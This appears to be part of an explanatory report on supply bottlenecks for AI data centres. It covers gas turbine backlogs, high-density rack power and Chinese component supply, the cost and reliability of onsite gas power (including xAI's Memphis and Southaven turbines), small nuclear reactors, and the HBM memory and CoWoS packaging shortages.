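Delivering 220 GW at 50 to 60 GW a year would take about four years. GE Vernova would need five to six years to deliver its 116 GW at its planned production rates, while Siemens Energy would need two to three years for its 69 GW. This fits with the IEA's figure of around five years, and with the fact that GE Vernova was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

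These calculations assume that the factories meet their targets. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW between April and June 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year. At that rate, it would take nearly ten years to clear the backlog. Deliveries vary from quarter to quarter, though, so the company could still meet its target of 20 GW.

The rush for gas turbines may be slowing. GE Vernova's backlog and reservations rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to the company. They reached 100 GW in March 2026 and 116 GW in June, but rose by only 6 GW in the third quarter, to 122 GW. If GE Vernova reached its target rate and shipped about 5 GW that quarter, it signed around 11 GW of new business, roughly half as much as in the previous quarter. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, and the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

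Some of this backlog could also disappear. A reservation holds a place in the production schedule for a customer who has not yet placed a firm order, and some customers who reserved out of fear of missing out may not buy. Cancelled reservations would shorten the wait for everyone else but leave the manufacturer with more capacity than it needs.

### Why manufacturers are expanding cautiously

Turbine orders hit their record around 2000, when US power companies ordered far more gas plants than the country turned out to need. Orders then collapsed, and they were weak again in the years before the current boom. A new factory takes years to build and has to stay busy for much longer to pay for itself, so a manufacturer that builds one in 2026 is betting on demand for turbines in the late 2030s. A full order book today gives little information about that demand.

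Most manufacturers have therefore chosen to increase output at their existing factories. Siemens Energy plans to reach 30 GW a year without enlarging its sites, and Mitsubishi is concentrating on short-term improvements, according to the IEA. In October 2025 GE Vernova still saw no case for going beyond 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported. By December it had a cheap plan to make an extra 2 GW a year at its existing plant in Belfort, France, and another 2 GW in Greenville, South Carolina. The Belfort turbines are an older 90 MW model that burns more fuel per unit of electricity, but the company has made more than 1,000 of them and needs no new investment to make more, according to GE Vernova (2025).

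In September 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was speeding up its additions to gas turbine capacity by 50% this year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. The 50% applies only to the capacity being added, so total output will rise by much less.

Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. GE Vernova reported higher profit margins in October, which it attributed partly to better prices, and doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. In December 2025, it had planned to spend about $10 billion on capital investment and research across the whole company over four years. The buyback limit is a maximum with no fixed deadline, and the investment plan may have grown since, but GE Vernova could afford to expand much faster if it expected the boom to last for decades. Expanding slowly means giving up some sales, but expanding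 too fast could leave a manufacturer with idle factories and falling prices for years.

The manufacturers' fortunes now depend more on AI than they used to. The IEA compared how closely the daily share prices of energy and AI companies moved together before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It found no statistically significant change for most of the energy sector. The link strengthened most for US nuclear companies and makers of large turbines and grid equipment. This suggests that investors would value these companies less if AI spending fell, though it doesn't prove that data centres caused their rise in value. Growing sales of transformers and other grid equipment give the largest manufacturers some protection, because utilities will need this equipment even if data centres grow less than expected.

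Smaller companies have less to lose and more ambitious plans. Caterpillar, whose Solar brand produced 1.2 GW of turbines in its best year, wants to increase production by 250% by 2030. Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing a supersonic airliner, plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028. For 2026, Bloom Energy aims for 2 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. If all three succeed, they will add several gigawatts a year. That would help developers who want to generate their own power, but it is small compared with 130 GW of orders.

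GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to add about 12 GW of annual gas turbine production capacity, and Mitsubishi plans to add a few GW more. That would let the leading manufacturers make perhaps 65 to 75 GW a year by 2030, about half of what customers ordered in 2025. Even if orders fell back to the 76 GW estimated for 2024, production would only roughly match them, so the backlog would shrink slowly, if at all. Waits will probably stay long until the end of the decade unless customers cancel many orders.

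### How denser server racks create new shortages

AI is also changing the electrical equipment that data centres need between the substation and the chip. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, takes up less than a square metre of floor. In 2020 a rack of Nvidia's Ampere generation held 32 chips of 400 watts each and needed about 13 kilowatts (kW). A rack of Blackwell chips, the current generation when the IEA wrote its report, holds 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and needs 130 kW, including networking and other equipment. Nvidia has announced racks of 600 kW for its Rubin generation, and 1,000 kW may follow.

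Designers pack the chips in a rack close together because they work as a single computer, and shorter connections between them waste less power and carry data faster. Dense packing makes it harder to deliver enough power in such a small space, but it doesn't change how much electricity a data centre of a given size needs. Servers that draw 100 MW fill about 770 racks at 130 kW each, or 170 racks at 600 kW, and the substation transformer can be the same in both cases.

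At 400 volts, a 600 kW rack would need 1,500 amperes of direct current. The cables would be thick and hot, and the IEA warns that with today's methods the power equipment would take up as much room as the computers. Doubling the voltage to 800 volts halves the current. Because heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, a cable could then have a quarter of the copper and lose no more heat.

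The new designs also distribute direct current instead of alternating current. In a conventional data centre, power is converted several times on its way to the chip, and each conversion wastes some of it. Converting the grid's alternating current to 800-volt direct current near where it enters the data centre removes some of these conversions.

An ordinary transformer can't do this, because a steady direct current doesn't produce a changing magnetic field. One option is a solid-state transformer. It uses semiconductor switches to turn the grid's current into one that alternates much faster, passes that through a small transformer, and converts the output to direct current. The faster the current alternates, the smaller the core can be. According to the IEA, solid-state transformers need 70% less material than traditional ones and control power more precisely. Their cores are ferrite, a magnetic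 ceramic, so they could also reduce demand for grain-oriented steel.

Solid-state transformers are unlikely to ease the shortage soon. Manufacturers don't yet sell large ones, and current designs are harder to cool and have a lower peak efficiency than the best conventional transformers. They would also mostly replace the smaller transformers on the site, so the developer would still have to wait for the large transformer at the substation.

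The switches and converters in these systems, known as power electronics, depend on two semiconductors. Silicon carbide handles the higher voltages, and gallium nitride suits the conversion to lower voltages for the rack and the chip. The IEA lists limited production capacity for silicon carbide devices as another bottleneck. The faster the dense racks spread, the more serious this bottleneck will become. Many data centres will keep conventional equipment, and even some new AI data centres will keep using 400-volt alternating current for a while.

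### China's share of the components

Much of the supply for these new systems comes from China, according to the IEA:

| Component or material | Use in data centres | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium | Gallium nitride chips that lower the voltage at the rack and chip | 99% of supply |
| Silicon carbide | Converting grid power to 800-volt direct current and stepping it down again | about 50% of supply |
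| High-purity silicon | Raw material for semiconductors | 95% of the market |
| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers | about 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing rapid swings in demand | about 99% of manufacturing capacity |

The gallium figure is higher than the 95% in the IEA's 2025 report. China also has almost all the capacity for making sodium-ion batteries, which might otherwise be an alternative to lithium.

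Developers can't get gas turbines quickly at any normal price because the factories are full. China's high share of the component market creates a different problem. Chinese components may be plentiful and cheap until a government restricts the trade, and a shortage could then begin within weeks. The IEA notes that trade restrictions have already targeted the batteries that data centres need and the minerals used in advanced power electronics.

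Silicon carbide shows how low prices can make a later shortage worse. Chinese manufacturers expanded so fast that prices fell, and the leading US producer went bankrupt in 2025. Buyers now have fewer other suppliers if Chinese exports stop.

Other countries could make more of these materials. Many countries refine aluminium ore, for example, and gallium is a by-product. But a new gallium plant has to compete with Chinese prices whenever trade is open, so private companies have little reason to build one without a subsidy or a long-term contract. Data centre owners could offer such contracts fairly cheaply, since the materials are a tiny part of the cost of an AI data centre.

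## Can data centres avoid the grid queue by generating their own power?

Some data centres can avoid the queue this way. By November 2026, US data centres had 4.9 GW of their own gas plants operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to research firm Cleanview's figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Over 80% of the more than 115 GW that developers had announced was still only planned. Off-grid developers also have to replace what the grid provides, including spare generators for breakdowns and a stable supply when demand jumps. This makes onsite power expensive, and it may not always be faster.

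### Why developers pay for their own plants

Leaving an AI data centre idle costs its owner far more than running it on expensive electricity. If a 100 MW data centre wastes $900 million of capital for each year it waits for power, a 1 GW one wastes $9 billion. Using onsite power at $200 per megawatt-hour instead of grid power at $60 would add about $0.9 billion to the larger centre's annual electricity bill, and opening five weeks earlier would offset that extra cost.

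Estimates of the revenue at stake vary widely. According to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Cleanview estimates $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which is $10 billion to $12 billion for a gigawatt. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, write that a company selling access to its AI models can earn $100 billion from the same gigawatt. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells market data to the industry and is much more optimistic about onsite power than the IEA. But even on Cleanview's estimate, six months' revenue would cover the roughly $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues give as the cost of a power plant for a 1 GW site.

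Many developers plan to run their own power plants until they get a grid connection, then keep them as backup. If the connection takes ten years, though, such a plant is hard to distinguish from a permanent one. Vantage Data Centers faced a wait of many years for a utility connection in Virginia, so it brought in eight gas turbines. They have supplied all the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

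A hybrid data centre uses its own generators and the grid together. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of generators and permission to draw 250 MW from the grid. The small connection is easier to get, but if all the generators stop while the data centre is at full load, the owner must cut demand by 750 MW or find that power elsewhere. A hybrid with a full-sized connection is well suited to the non-firm service that grid operators are starting to offer, because it can run on its own generators during the few hours when the grid is strained.

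Few developers try to rely on onsite power permanently. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge counted 12 projects, totalling 10.6 GW, that use onsite generation as their main supply, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

Some developers build next to an existing power station instead. In May 2026 the Texas regulator approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. This can be quick because the plant already exists, but it takes power away from other customers. Under both such arrangements Texas had approved by then, the data centre must cut its demand or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, and the plant must return its full output to the grid.

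### The turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi

The largest completed example in the IEA's report is in Memphis, Tennessee, and matches Colossus 1, the data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX). xAI started it up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to Cleanview. Aerial photographs later showed 35 gas turbines, though the local permit covered only 15. Memphis Flyer's *Temporary xAI turbines to be removed in coming months* reported that the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, estimated their capacity at 421 MW.

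xAI's Memphis data centre began receiving 150 MW from a new substation on 1 May 2025, with 150 MW of batteries as backup, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The company began removing its gas turbines but kept about half until a second substation was ready, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. Cleanview says satellite images suggest the second substation is now complete, which would give the site 300 MW of grid power.

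Colossus 1 shows that on-site turbines can power a data centre until it connects to the grid, but it was an easy case. Its first grid connection came within a year of the project's announcement, while the IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many places. The turbines let the company start computing months earlier, but they never had to keep the data centre running through years of breakdowns and maintenance.

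Its successor, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state allowed temporary turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 the plant had 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1.775 GW, according to Gaffney. Regulators had approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in March, so the temporary turbines are largely a bridge to another onsite plant rather than to the grid.

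On 31 July the company said it had agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). On 30 October a federal judge let a lawsuit against the turbines proceed and ruled that they were not exempt from air permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to start up this quickly. The company still announced two more data centres at Southaven around the same time (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

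### What satellites show about the other projects

To find out how many announced plants were going ahead, the IEA examined satellite images of 63 of them, with a combined capacity of 50 GW, in February 2025 and February 2026:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 | Capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | nearly 90% | 75% | 37.5 GW |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% | 5 GW |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% | 5.5 GW |
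| Complete or nearly so | 5% | about 5% | 2.5 GW |

Developers had thus started work on about 7 GW more in a year, but the share at or near completion had hardly changed.

Satellite images can show whether a developer has cleared land, laid foundations or delivered turbines. Fermi America's website described its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, for instance, but images showed no noticeable work for months, according to Cleanview. Images can also reveal more activity than a company admits. In June 2026 they showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites. The following month, regulators counted 69 at Southaven alone, more than double the number the company had acknowledged.

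Images can't show whether a developer has a tenant, a loan, a turbine production slot or enough gas. Fermi, for example, stopped because it had no tenant and so could not raise money. Gas contracts are often more revealing. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the pending air permit for the Nexus Hubbard campus covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the gas under contract could run only about 750 MW.

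The IEA could track 50 GW of a pipeline of more than 75 GW, and this sample probably makes the pipeline look more advanced than it is. Projects without a definite site can't be photographed, and they are unlikely to be close to opening. However, images go out of date quickly because developers can bring in mobile turbines within months.

Construction has sped up since February. Operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). Part of the increase may be due to a change in method, because Cleanview moved from occasional reports to a tracker that lists each generator. The new plants include one at Novva's data centre in West Jordan, Utah, which began operating with almost no media attention. In September, OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford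 County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each.

### How much spare capacity a reliable plant needs

Data centres typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the year, which allows about five minutes of outages a year at the lower target and half a minute at the higher. A single gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. The owner therefore has to install more turbines than the data centre's demand requires, which engineers call overbuild.

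Consider a data centre that always draws 1 GW from 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. With exactly ten turbines, all ten must work at once. If they fail independently of each other, the probability of that is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The data centre would lack full power for 40% of the year. With an eleventh turbine, it has enough power if any one turbine is out of service. In general, with n turbines, the probability that exactly k of them work is:

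P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding up P(k) for every k from 0 to 9 gives the share of the year in which fewer than ten turbines work:

| Turbines | Capacity | Time short of full power per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 3,515 hours |
| 11 | 1.1 GW | 893 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 171 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
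| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |
| 17 | 1.7 GW | 20 seconds |

Sixteen 100 MW turbines meet the 99.999% target and seventeen meet the 99.9999% target. This matches the top of the IEA's range, which is roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more for a 1 GW data centre. Thirteen turbines, at the bottom of the range, would fall short for 27 hours a year, while even the weaker grids in advanced economies are out for only 5 to 10 hours. Smaller turbines make the same capacity more reliable, because each breakdown removes less of it. Twenty-six 50 MW turbines also total 1.3 GW, but would fall short for just under two hours a year.

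Smaller turbines cost more per kilowatt, however. The IEA assumes a cost of $2,500 per kilowatt for 50 MW turbines and $2,000 for 100 MW turbines. Limiting the shortfall to about three minutes would take 28 of the 50 MW turbines, costing $3.5 billion, or 16 of the 100 MW turbines, costing $3.2 billion. The larger turbines would cost less in total even though they need 200 MW more capacity.

If the turbines are less reliable, sharply more of them are needed. With each available only 85% of the time, limiting the shortfall to about five minutes requires 21 turbines of 100 MW, or 2.1 GW in total.

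This calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Owners can schedule maintenance so that few turbines are out of service together, and most data centres draw less than their maximum for much of the year. But it also assumes that nothing can stop several turbines at once, which is wrong if they all get their gas from one pipeline. A pipeline that failed for one day every ten years would cut off the gas for an average of 144 minutes a year, nearly 50 times the shortfall with sixteen turbines, and adding more turbines would not help. The owner would need a second pipeline, turbines that can also burn stored liquid fuel, or diesel generators.

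In July 2026, the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia were offline for 24 hours, Axios reported. The site had to run on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already making the air unhealthy. Unrelated breakdowns would hardly ever stop a whole plant for a day, so the turbines probably shared a weakness.

Customers may accept less reliable power if it is cheaper. Microsoft says its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta can achieve 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%, and it has no onsite generation for the AI chips there. An off-grid owner who accepted 99.9%, or nearly nine hours a year without full power, would need fourteen turbines instead of sixteen. This would save $400 million, but the turbines would still have 40% more capacity than the data centre uses.

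### What onsite power costs

Spare turbines that rarely run make up a large part of the cost of onsite power. The IEA estimates that reliable onsite power in the United States costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time. Large industrial users pay as little as $60 for grid power in some states, including Texas and Louisiana. Even with 95% availability, onsite power costs more than grid power in much of the country.

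The fuel itself is fairly cheap there. At 40% efficiency, a turbine burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour of electricity. The IEA assumes a US gas price of $4 per MBtu, which gives a fuel cost of $34. In Europe, where gas averaged around $12 in 2025, the fuel alone costs about $102. This explains most of the difference between the two regions:

| | Onsite gas power, per MWh | Grid power for industry, per MWh |
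|---|---|---|
| United States | $180–220 at 85% availability | from $60 in the cheapest states |
| European Union | $190–300 at the reliability of local grids | $150 on average |

The table shows why nearly all the projects are in the United States. It doesn't show that Europeans pay a smaller premium for comparable power, because the rows use different standards of reliability and the US grid price is for the cheapest states.

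The rest of the cost depends heavily on how quickly the plant has to pay for itself. The 2.1 GW plant in the example would cost $4.2 billion. At the IEA's 7% cost of capital and 70% load factor, that comes to $65 per megawatt-hour over 20 years or $167 over five. Fuel and about $7 for maintenance bring the total to $106 or $208. The IEA's estimate is close to the five-year result, so the agency may have assumed a short payback period or included costs that this calculation omits. An owner who plans to run the plant for 20 years could pay much less than $180, while $200 may be about right for a temporary plant that the owner replaces after five years.

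### Sudden changes in demand

A plant with enough turbines can still fail to keep up with rapid changes in the data centre's demand. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes how demand can swing between full load and almost nothing in fractions of a second when the chips pause together during training to exchange results.

A generator's speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the generator's rotation, so the generator slows down until the turbine burns more fuel. On a large grid, thousands of heavy generators share the jump and none slows by much. An off-grid plant has only its own generators, so the same jump slows them more.

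Power demand from AI training can rise much faster than a gas turbine can increase its output. In the IEA's example, a training block goes from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative turbine that is already running can raise its output by half its capacity in a minute, so a 50 MW unit would take 58 seconds to add the same 24 MW, about 230 times as long.

A battery can supply the difference almost instantly, and it doesn't need to store much energy to do so. In this example, it would deliver 24 MW at first and less and less as the turbine caught up:

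½ × 24 MW × 58 seconds ≈ 0.19 MWh

Three electric cars hold about that much energy, but the battery has to release it very fast, so developers have to buy batteries with a high power rating. The battery can also cover a breakdown until a spare turbine is running. A spare 100 MW turbine takes around five minutes to start and reach full output, and supplying 100 MW for that time takes about 8 MWh.

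According to Holbrook and colleagues, demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbines' shafts and wore them out. They say xAI installed its 150 MW of batteries for this reason, although the local chamber of commerce described the batteries as backup for outages and a way to reduce demand on the grid. The batteries could well serve all three purposes. Batteries are now a substantial part of onsite plants. Across the data centre customers of Liberty Energy, a US power supplier, battery power averages half of gas capacity.

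Operators can also smooth demand with software that runs unneeded calculations on the chips during pauses. This protects the turbines but wastes electricity the data centre is short of.

### Whether onsite power is faster, and how much to expect by 2030

The IEA doubts that onsite generation is a faster way to power data centres at scale. Waits for large turbines are about as long as waits for many grid connections, and a plant also needs permits and often a pipeline.

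Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, supports this view. In April 2026 the developer replaced its planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less. In July a state official rejected the route of the gas pipeline, and in August the state's supreme court suspended the air permit proceedings. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW only in mid-2028, if the project overcame its remaining obstacles. Nebius, which is building a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey, also replaced its planned gas plant with fuel cells after it had trouble getting a permit.

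But onsite power has been faster for some. Vantage and xAI had data centres running on mobile turbines while others waited in connection queues. Developers are also getting around the turbine shortage by increasingly ordering reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and which utilities rarely buy. According to Holbrook and colleagues, 22 manufacturers of generating equipment had won large orders for off-grid data centres by September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines for the Shackelford campus, plans to triple its production to around 10 GW a year by 2030.

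The IEA's doubt is therefore justified for a developer who orders a large turbine today, but less so for one who can use engines or buy another company's place in a turbine queue. One such place sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included, which is a small premium compared with the value of opening a year earlier. As more developers take these routes, pipelines, switchgear and electricians may run short instead.

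The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity worldwide by 2030. This would supply only 9 to 20 GW of demand, because sites install more capacity than they need. In the United States, onsite gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. The 15 GW estimate now looks too low, since US plants in operation or under construction in November already totalled 20.7 GW, and developers have until 2030 to finish them and start others. Even 27 GW could prove too low if most of these projects succeed.

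SemiAnalysis predicts a far larger role for onsite power, expecting it to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. It reports 75 GW of firm orders for onsite power equipment. Its forecast depends on a very high estimate of total growth, with US additions rising from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. In the IEA's Base Case, the whole world would need only about 70 to 90 GW of new connections over five years. The orders are better evidence than announcements, but some buyers have ordered turbines without a site to put them on. SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW of computing equipment to run on onsite power by the end of 2026. That is compatible with Cleanview's 4.9 GW of generators, because cooling uses some of the power and some of the generators are spare.

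### Small nuclear reactors

Technology companies also hope to use small modular reactors, which would be much smaller than today's nuclear plants and built largely in factories. According to the IEA, the planned capacity of such reactors for data centres had reached 45 GW by January 2026, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Most of this capacity is conditional. Some deals are power purchase contracts, but others are partnerships, pre-orders or memoranda of understanding, which commit the parties to little. The start-up Deep Fission alone announced reactors for 12.5 GW of data centres and other large users.

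The first commercial small reactors should start around 2030, so they can supply almost no power to data centres before then. The IEA expects nuclear generation for data centres to rise from around 75 TWh to nearly 120 TWh in 2030, whereas all 45 GW of small reactors would produce 394 TWh a year if they ran constantly. Most of the nuclear power that data centres use in 2030 will have to come from existing large reactors. These include Three Mile Island, which Microsoft's supplier aims to restart in 2027, and Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, from which Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW.

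## Why did memory chips become scarce?

Memory chips became scarce because each generation of accelerators needs far more memory than the last, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind that accelerators use, also takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. The three main manufacturers all expect supply to be tight in 2028, and one of them, SK hynix, expects the shortage to last until 2030.

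### From silicon wafer to server

Nvidia designs its processors but pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC builds the circuits in hundreds of steps on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.

Memory manufacturers make HBM in their own factories by stacking eight or twelve thin dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in every phone and computer. Thousands of connections run vertically through the silicon, so the stack can send out far more data at once than a single die.

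Accelerators need this speed because an AI model consists of billions of numbers, and the accelerator has to read many of them from memory for each word it generates. At 5,000 gigabytes (GB) a second, reading 100 GB takes 0.02 seconds. Memory with a thirtieth of that speed would take 0.6 seconds, and the processor would spend most of that time waiting. These speeds are realistic. An accelerator needs several thousand GB a second, and HBM can be tens of times faster than conventional memory, according to Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？*

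Advanced packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the processor and several HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose wiring is faster than a circuit board's because it is shorter and finer. Server manufacturers then mount the finished packages on boards and fit the boards into racks with networking and cooling equipment. Many more companies can do this assembly work than can make the chips.

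The earlier stages have few suppliers because they are expensive and hard to master. *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026) reported that TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Only three large companies make advanced memory: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A newcomer would have to spend tens of billions of dollars and then learn to make chips with few enough defects to be profitable. In packaging, Intel, Samsung and others offer alternatives to CoWoS, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he knew of no other company mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's biggest.

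### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

In 2025, packaging was one of the main limits on the supply of high-end chips. TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity, which it expects to grow by more than 80% a year on average between 2022 and 2027 (Bu, 2026, *AI算力瓶颈松动？*). Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), so TSMC can add packaging capacity much sooner than a memory manufacturer can open a new factory. As packaging output rose, demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exceeded supply, and memory became the binding constraint in the second half of 2025.

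Packaging is still scarce, though. In July 2026 Wei called TSMC's packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). In September TSMC was still short of capacity, both in packaging and on its most advanced production lines for processors (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). It was reportedly considering raising packaging prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

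The packaging shortage could end in 2027. Investors cited by Bu expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% in June 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. For 2027, the bank Morgan Stanley forecasts that the main customers will want 2.68 million wafers' worth of CoWoS packaging, nearly twice as much as in 2026. If TSMC reaches the rumoured 200,000 wafers a month, it could process 2.4 million a year, about 10% less than those customers want. Its partner companies were expected to add 50,000 to 60,000 a month in 2026, or 600,000 to 720,000 a year, which would more than close the gap. But TSMC will probably not run at 200,000 a month from January, and customers may want more than Morgan Stanley expects.

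### Why the shortage was so sudden

The leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 GB of memory each. Those of 2027 will have more than 1,000 GB, according to figures from SemiAnalysis that Spencer and colleagues cite. Larger AI models need more memory, and so do long conversations and documents, because the GPU stores data computed from the earlier text while it works. Part of the growth comes from larger packages. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two processor dies in one package, whereas its predecessor had one.

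The memory industry has to make all this from a limited number of wafers, and a wafer used for HBM yields only about a third as many gigabytes. The vertical connections take up space on each die, and stacking creates more opportunities for defects. If each layer has a 99% chance of coming through the stacking process intact, the chance that a whole stack does is:

8 layers: 0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

12 layers: 0.99¹² ≈ 89%

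Making more HBM therefore reduces the total supply of memory. Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory from 100 wafers. If it switches 30 of those wafers to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM, so its total output falls by 20%. Demand from AI data centres has created a shortage for other buyers in this way. Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles now find it hard to avoid raising their prices (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

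At first, sales from stock made up for the shortage of new chips. Inventories fell from almost four months' worth in late 2024 to about three weeks' worth in late 2025. If sales had been steady, about 14 weeks' worth, or a quarter of the year's sales, would have come from stock. The real share was probably smaller, because rising sales also shorten the time a given stock will last. Once stocks had run down, buyers had to compete for current production.

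Memory chip prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026 because neither supply nor demand could adjust quickly. Manufacturers could not open new factories for two years, and the owners of AI data centres had little reason to buy less. An idle data centre wastes so much capital that its owner will pay almost any price for the memory it lacks. Much of the reduction in purchases therefore came from buyers of cheaper devices.

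High prices for ordinary memory push up the price of HBM. A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer. According to *美光电话会* (Bao, 2026), Micron said in September that its HBM prices for 2027 had risen sharply and that this had narrowed the gap between the profit margins of HBM and ordinary DRAM. Ordinary memory had thus become more profitable than HBM, which gives manufacturers a reason not to switch too many wafers to HBM.

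The shortage has been very profitable for memory manufacturers. Micron's revenue for the quarter to early September was $54.2 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron can't have increased its output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the growth must have come from higher prices. In results published in the following weeks, SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80%. Samsung's semiconductor business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) on revenue of 147.1 trillion won between July and September, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

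### What a ceiling of 25 GW means

Analysts whom Spencer and colleagues cite estimate that current HBM production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The Blackwell rack, which holds 72 accelerators and needs 130 kW, gives an idea of how many chips that is:

130 kW ÷ 72 ≈ 1.8 kW per accelerator

25 GW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 14 million accelerators a year

If each accelerator has 200 GB of memory, somewhat more than the leading systems of 2023 had, 14 million of them need 2.8 billion GB.

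The world's data centres drew about 55 GW on average in 2025, so a ceiling of 25 GW of new AI servers a year would allow a very large addition, even though servers rarely run at full power and some replace older ones. The IEA considers the ceiling broadly in line with the growth in its Base Case.

The ceiling can move, because it depends on how much memory each kilowatt of servers needs as well as on how much memory the industry makes:

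Ceiling = memory supply ÷ memory per kilowatt of servers

In the example, each kilowatt of servers needs about 110 GB of HBM. If manufacturers made 50% more HBM but designers also put 50% more into each kilowatt of servers, the ceiling would remain at 25 GW. This could easily happen, since memory per system is growing fast. Newer systems also use more power, but with the same HBM supply, the ceiling falls if memory per system grows faster than power per system.

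Designers can also raise the ceiling by using less memory in each accelerator. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (Dong, 2026), some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks. SK hynix said its customers want to build more accelerators from a limited amount of HBM. The dies that make 100 stacks of 12 layers would make 150 stacks of 8. If memory were the only limit, and nothing else about the servers changed, the ceiling would rise from 25 to 37.5 GW.

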